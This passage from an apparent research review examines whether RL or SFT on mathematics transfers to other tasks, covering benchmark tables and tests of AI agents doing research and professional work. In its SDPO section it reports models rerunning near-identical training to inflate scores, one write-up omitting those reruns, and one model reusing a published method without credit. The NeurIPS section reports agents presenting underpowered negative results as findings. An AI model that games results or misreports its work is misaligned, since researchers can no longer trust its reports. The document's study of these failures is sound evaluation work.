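To remove this difference, Huan and colleagues trained one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. The SFT version learned to imitate solutions from a larger Qwen model that had the right final answer. The reinforcement-learning (RL) version was trained on the problems with an outcome reward. The table gives the scores in percent.

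| Benchmark | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 37.0 | 38.0 |
| MATH-500 | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
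| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (facts or inventions) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The two versions ended up with similar scores in mathematics but diverged in programming. RL raised the programming score by 10.9 points, although the training covered only mathematics, while SFT lowered it by 7.8. Both versions gained more than 13 points on the science questions. The healthcare score, which probably depends more on knowing facts, barely changed.

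Some of the biggest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. ACPBench is used here as a multiple-choice test, and the base model's 10.7% is below chance for any number of options up to nine. Most likely the base model didn't give its answers in the required form, and either kind of training fixed that. On HaluEval, SFT may have caused the model to stop giving answers in the required form. Guessing whether a statement is factual or invented would be right about half the time, so the SFT model's score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring program couldn't find a verdict in its output. That is a nuisance for users, but it doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to recognize invented statements.

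The index magnifies these cases because it divides by the starting score. On tasks that need little reasoning, the RL version's index is 29, but only about 5 without CoQA. RL did no harm on those tasks, which is a weaker claim than that mathematics improved them. On other reasoning tasks, applying the formula to the scores in the table gives 84 for RL and 86 for SFT, although Huan and colleagues list 79.6 and 68.6. Without ACPBench, the calculated figures fall to 15 and roughly zero. The index therefore exaggerates the transfer, but RL's advantage over SFT is clearer without ACPBench.

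The index can also be misleadingly high when a model barely improves at mathematics, because the formula divides by that improvement. This happened with another SFT version, which was trained to imitate solutions that the larger model had written without extended reasoning. It improved very little at mathematics, and its index for other reasoning is 741.5, by far the highest of the three.

The plain ratio of gains in percentage points is easier to interpret. The RL version gained an average of 26 points in mathematics and 9.5 on the other reasoning tests, excluding ACPBench, for a transfer ratio of 0.36. The SFT version's ratio is 0.04. Any transfer ratio depends on the difficulty of the tests, but both versions were tested on the same ones.

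The experiment lacks a control trained with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Qwen models improved on MATH-500 even with random rewards, so such rewards might also have raised the programming and science scores here. In that case, RL would have made the model better at using what it already knew, and the mathematics would have been incidental. This is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because a Llama model trained by RL on mathematics also has high indices in the longer list (88.5 and 76.1), and Llama models had mostly gained nothing from random rewards.

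### Learning from one's own solutions

The later version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, attributes the transfer to on-policy training, in which a model learns from solutions it wrote itself. RL usually works this way, while ordinary SFT uses solutions from another source. According to this version, on-policy training helps transfer whether the model is trained with RL or supervised learning.

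The toy model of outcome rewards suggests why this could matter. Let s now be the probability that a model writes a certain word, with s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) as before. Imitating a solution that contains the word pushes z up with strength 1 − s. An outcome reward pushes z by s(1 − s)(a − g) on average, where a − g is the difference in success rate between solutions with and without the word. If s is 0.001 and a − g is 0.5, the push from imitation is 0.999, about 2,000 times the average push of 0.0005 from the reward.

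RL therefore barely changes the probability of words the model rarely uses, whereas training the model to imitate a teacher gives it the teacher's habits. The model writes emails and summaries with the same parameters, so the new habits can appear there too.

Huan and colleagues found signs of this. One prompt was to write a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets. In the RL version's email, only 14 tokens (words or parts of words) had a different rank among the base model's likely choices, and most suited the task, such as "formally". The SFT version's text had 158, including many repetitions of "Wait". Over a wider set of prompts, the tokens chosen by the RL version had moved by 0.98 places on average, compared with 10.6 for the SFT version that imitated solutions without extended reasoning.

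Their evidence from inside the models is less convincing. They measured how far training had shifted a model's internal activity. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the shift was 36.9 for the RL version and 38.2 for the main SFT version, yet the two versions averaged 53.2% and 21.1% on those tasks. The other SFT version shifted three times as far but scored higher than the main one, at 29.0%.

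The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, could instead explain the drift. SFT used a rate 50 times as high as RL did over about the same number of training steps, and large updates could damage a model's other skills regardless of where the solutions came from. The on-policy experiments in the ICML version count against this explanation only if the supervised runs they compare used similar learning rates.

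### Gains in chemistry and biology

SU-01, the 30-billion-parameter olympiad model, provides a larger-scale test of transfer. Its reinforcement learning used only mathematics and physics, but Li and colleagues also tested it on FrontierScience, a benchmark of olympiad-style and research-style questions in three subjects. The table shows the scores of SU-01 and its starting model, in percent.

| Subject | Olympiad-style, before | Olympiad-style, after | Research-style, before | Research-style, after |
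|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 57.5 | 62.5 | 0 | 10 |
| Chemistry | 57.5 | 69.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Biology | 27.5 | 25.0 | 0 | 15 |

On the olympiad-style questions, chemistry improved by 12 points, more than twice as much as physics, which the model had practised. Biology fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. The scores don't support any explanation of this difference, such as that chemistry involves calculation and biology involves facts. The overall scores imply that biology makes up a tenth of the questions. If there are ten biology questions with four attempts each, which fits the reported scores, the fall is a single attempt out of 40.

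The pattern reverses on the research-style questions, where SU-01 improved in biology but not in chemistry. The scores are consistent with 20 questions per subject, which would mean that SU-01 solved seven of the 60 and its starting model solved two. GPT-5.5 scored 36.7% on the same questions.

The gain in chemistry is large enough to take seriously, but it may not come from training on mathematics. Li and colleagues describe chemistry and biology as untrained domains, which is true only of the reinforcement learning. The solutions that SU-01 imitated beforehand also covered general science, programming and ordinary conversation. Scores taken between the two stages would show whether chemistry improved during imitation or during reinforcement learning.

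Training on other kinds of reasoning can also improve mathematics, as it did for the model that practised logic puzzles and got better at olympiad problems. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A second model graded each answer against a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. For example, an answer that earns 5, 1 and 0 on criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2 gets a reward of 0.6. Only the grader could see the source document.

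| Benchmark | Before | After | Change in the odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.5 | 85.4 | ×1.07 |
| MATH | 50.1 | 52.9 | ×1.12 |
| GPQA Main | 25.2 | 33.9 | ×1.52 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.2 | 32.3 | ×1.49 |

The model gained far more on science than on mathematics, even when measured in odds, so GSM8K's smaller room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference. Transfer seems to have been strongest on the questions most like those in training. However, the model's starting score on GPQA was at the level of random guessing among four options, and some of its gain could come from answering in a more usable form. Bhattarai and colleagues had only one training run and warn against treating the gains as stable estimates. Because the model was trained on science, the study doesn't show whether training on mathematics would have helped as much.

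### Epoch's own work

Most of these benchmarks have stored answers or programs that check the result, but much professional work has neither. Epoch AI therefore tested models on tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the models to the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the grading rubric. In February, another Epoch researcher had tried to automate his own tasks, and the AI failed all of them.

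*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempt, and they struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to improve a draft by reviewing it.

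A rubric score of 82% can overstate how useful a piece of work is. If the missing 18% includes the main finding, someone still has to redo the analysis.

Results on freelance work are similar. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, in fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test began. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that a model could do the whole job.

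### Inventing a training method

AI research is a better comparison with mathematical research because it also requires new ideas and long chains of work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test of whether a model can invent a training method as good as a recently published human one. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to beat a strong existing method.

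Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. At equal training time, the part that counted as a method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, and Sol seems to have copied that part from earlier work.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Repeating runs raises the best score because scores vary by chance. If they vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat the method's average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5's notes describe the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them in passing, while Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length without making clear that they had little effect or already existed.

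The models had other problems besides a lack of ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, showed signs of having memorised SDPO. Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing it, without mentioning where the method came from, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO, got several bad results and gave up on it. A good researcher who knew the method worked would have suspected a bug.

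### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task. They took the central research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing power for experiments and full web access. The people who wrote the papers then graded what the agent wrote as they would a conference submission.

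Both authors clearly rejected the agents' work, giving it overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Originality scored highest, at 3 and 2 out of 4. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their initial ideas closely resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and presented the negative results as substantive findings, even though experiments that small would often miss a real effect.

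The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours, or 7% of the available time, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds, their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Referees of AI-written mathematical proofs had also complained about exposition, but a proof could still pass if its argument was correct. Better writing wouldn't have saved this study because its design was wrong.

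The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own way of answering the question. Peer review is also noisy. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS's own experiments, which found that about half of accepted papers would be rejected if the process were rerun. But that noise matters most for borderline papers, and these weren't borderline. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, had nearly all the same faults, so the original software probably didn't cause them.

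### What the failures can tell us about olympiad training

Agents do much better at AI research when they have a number to improve. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts, including making a small language model train more efficiently. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that models differed widely in how well they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted noisy results. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the components of the winning runs all resembled existing work.

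Training on checkable answers may explain the faults in the Epoch tests and the two rejected papers, since it doesn't teach a model to judge whether a result is interesting or to report that a week's work led nowhere.

One would also expect these failures from an inexperienced researcher who had never seen an olympiad problem. The tasks were long and open-ended, and any model might find them hard. As with the open problems, outsiders have no version of these models without contest training to compare them with. Olympiad training could have helped a great deal and still left the models failing, only less badly, and any success could have been due to something else in their training.

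Comparing models with different strengths doesn't solve this problem. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but puts it behind Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, by 164 to 167. The two tied on Epoch's own staff tasks in October. A lead in mathematics evidently doesn't guarantee a lead elsewhere, but OpenAI and Anthropic train their models too differently for the comparison to show what mathematics contributed. Huan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of mathematical training because they controlled the fine-tuning, though not the mathematics their base model had already learned. But their model had only 14 billion parameters and would have had little chance of producing a publishable paper however it was fine-tuned.
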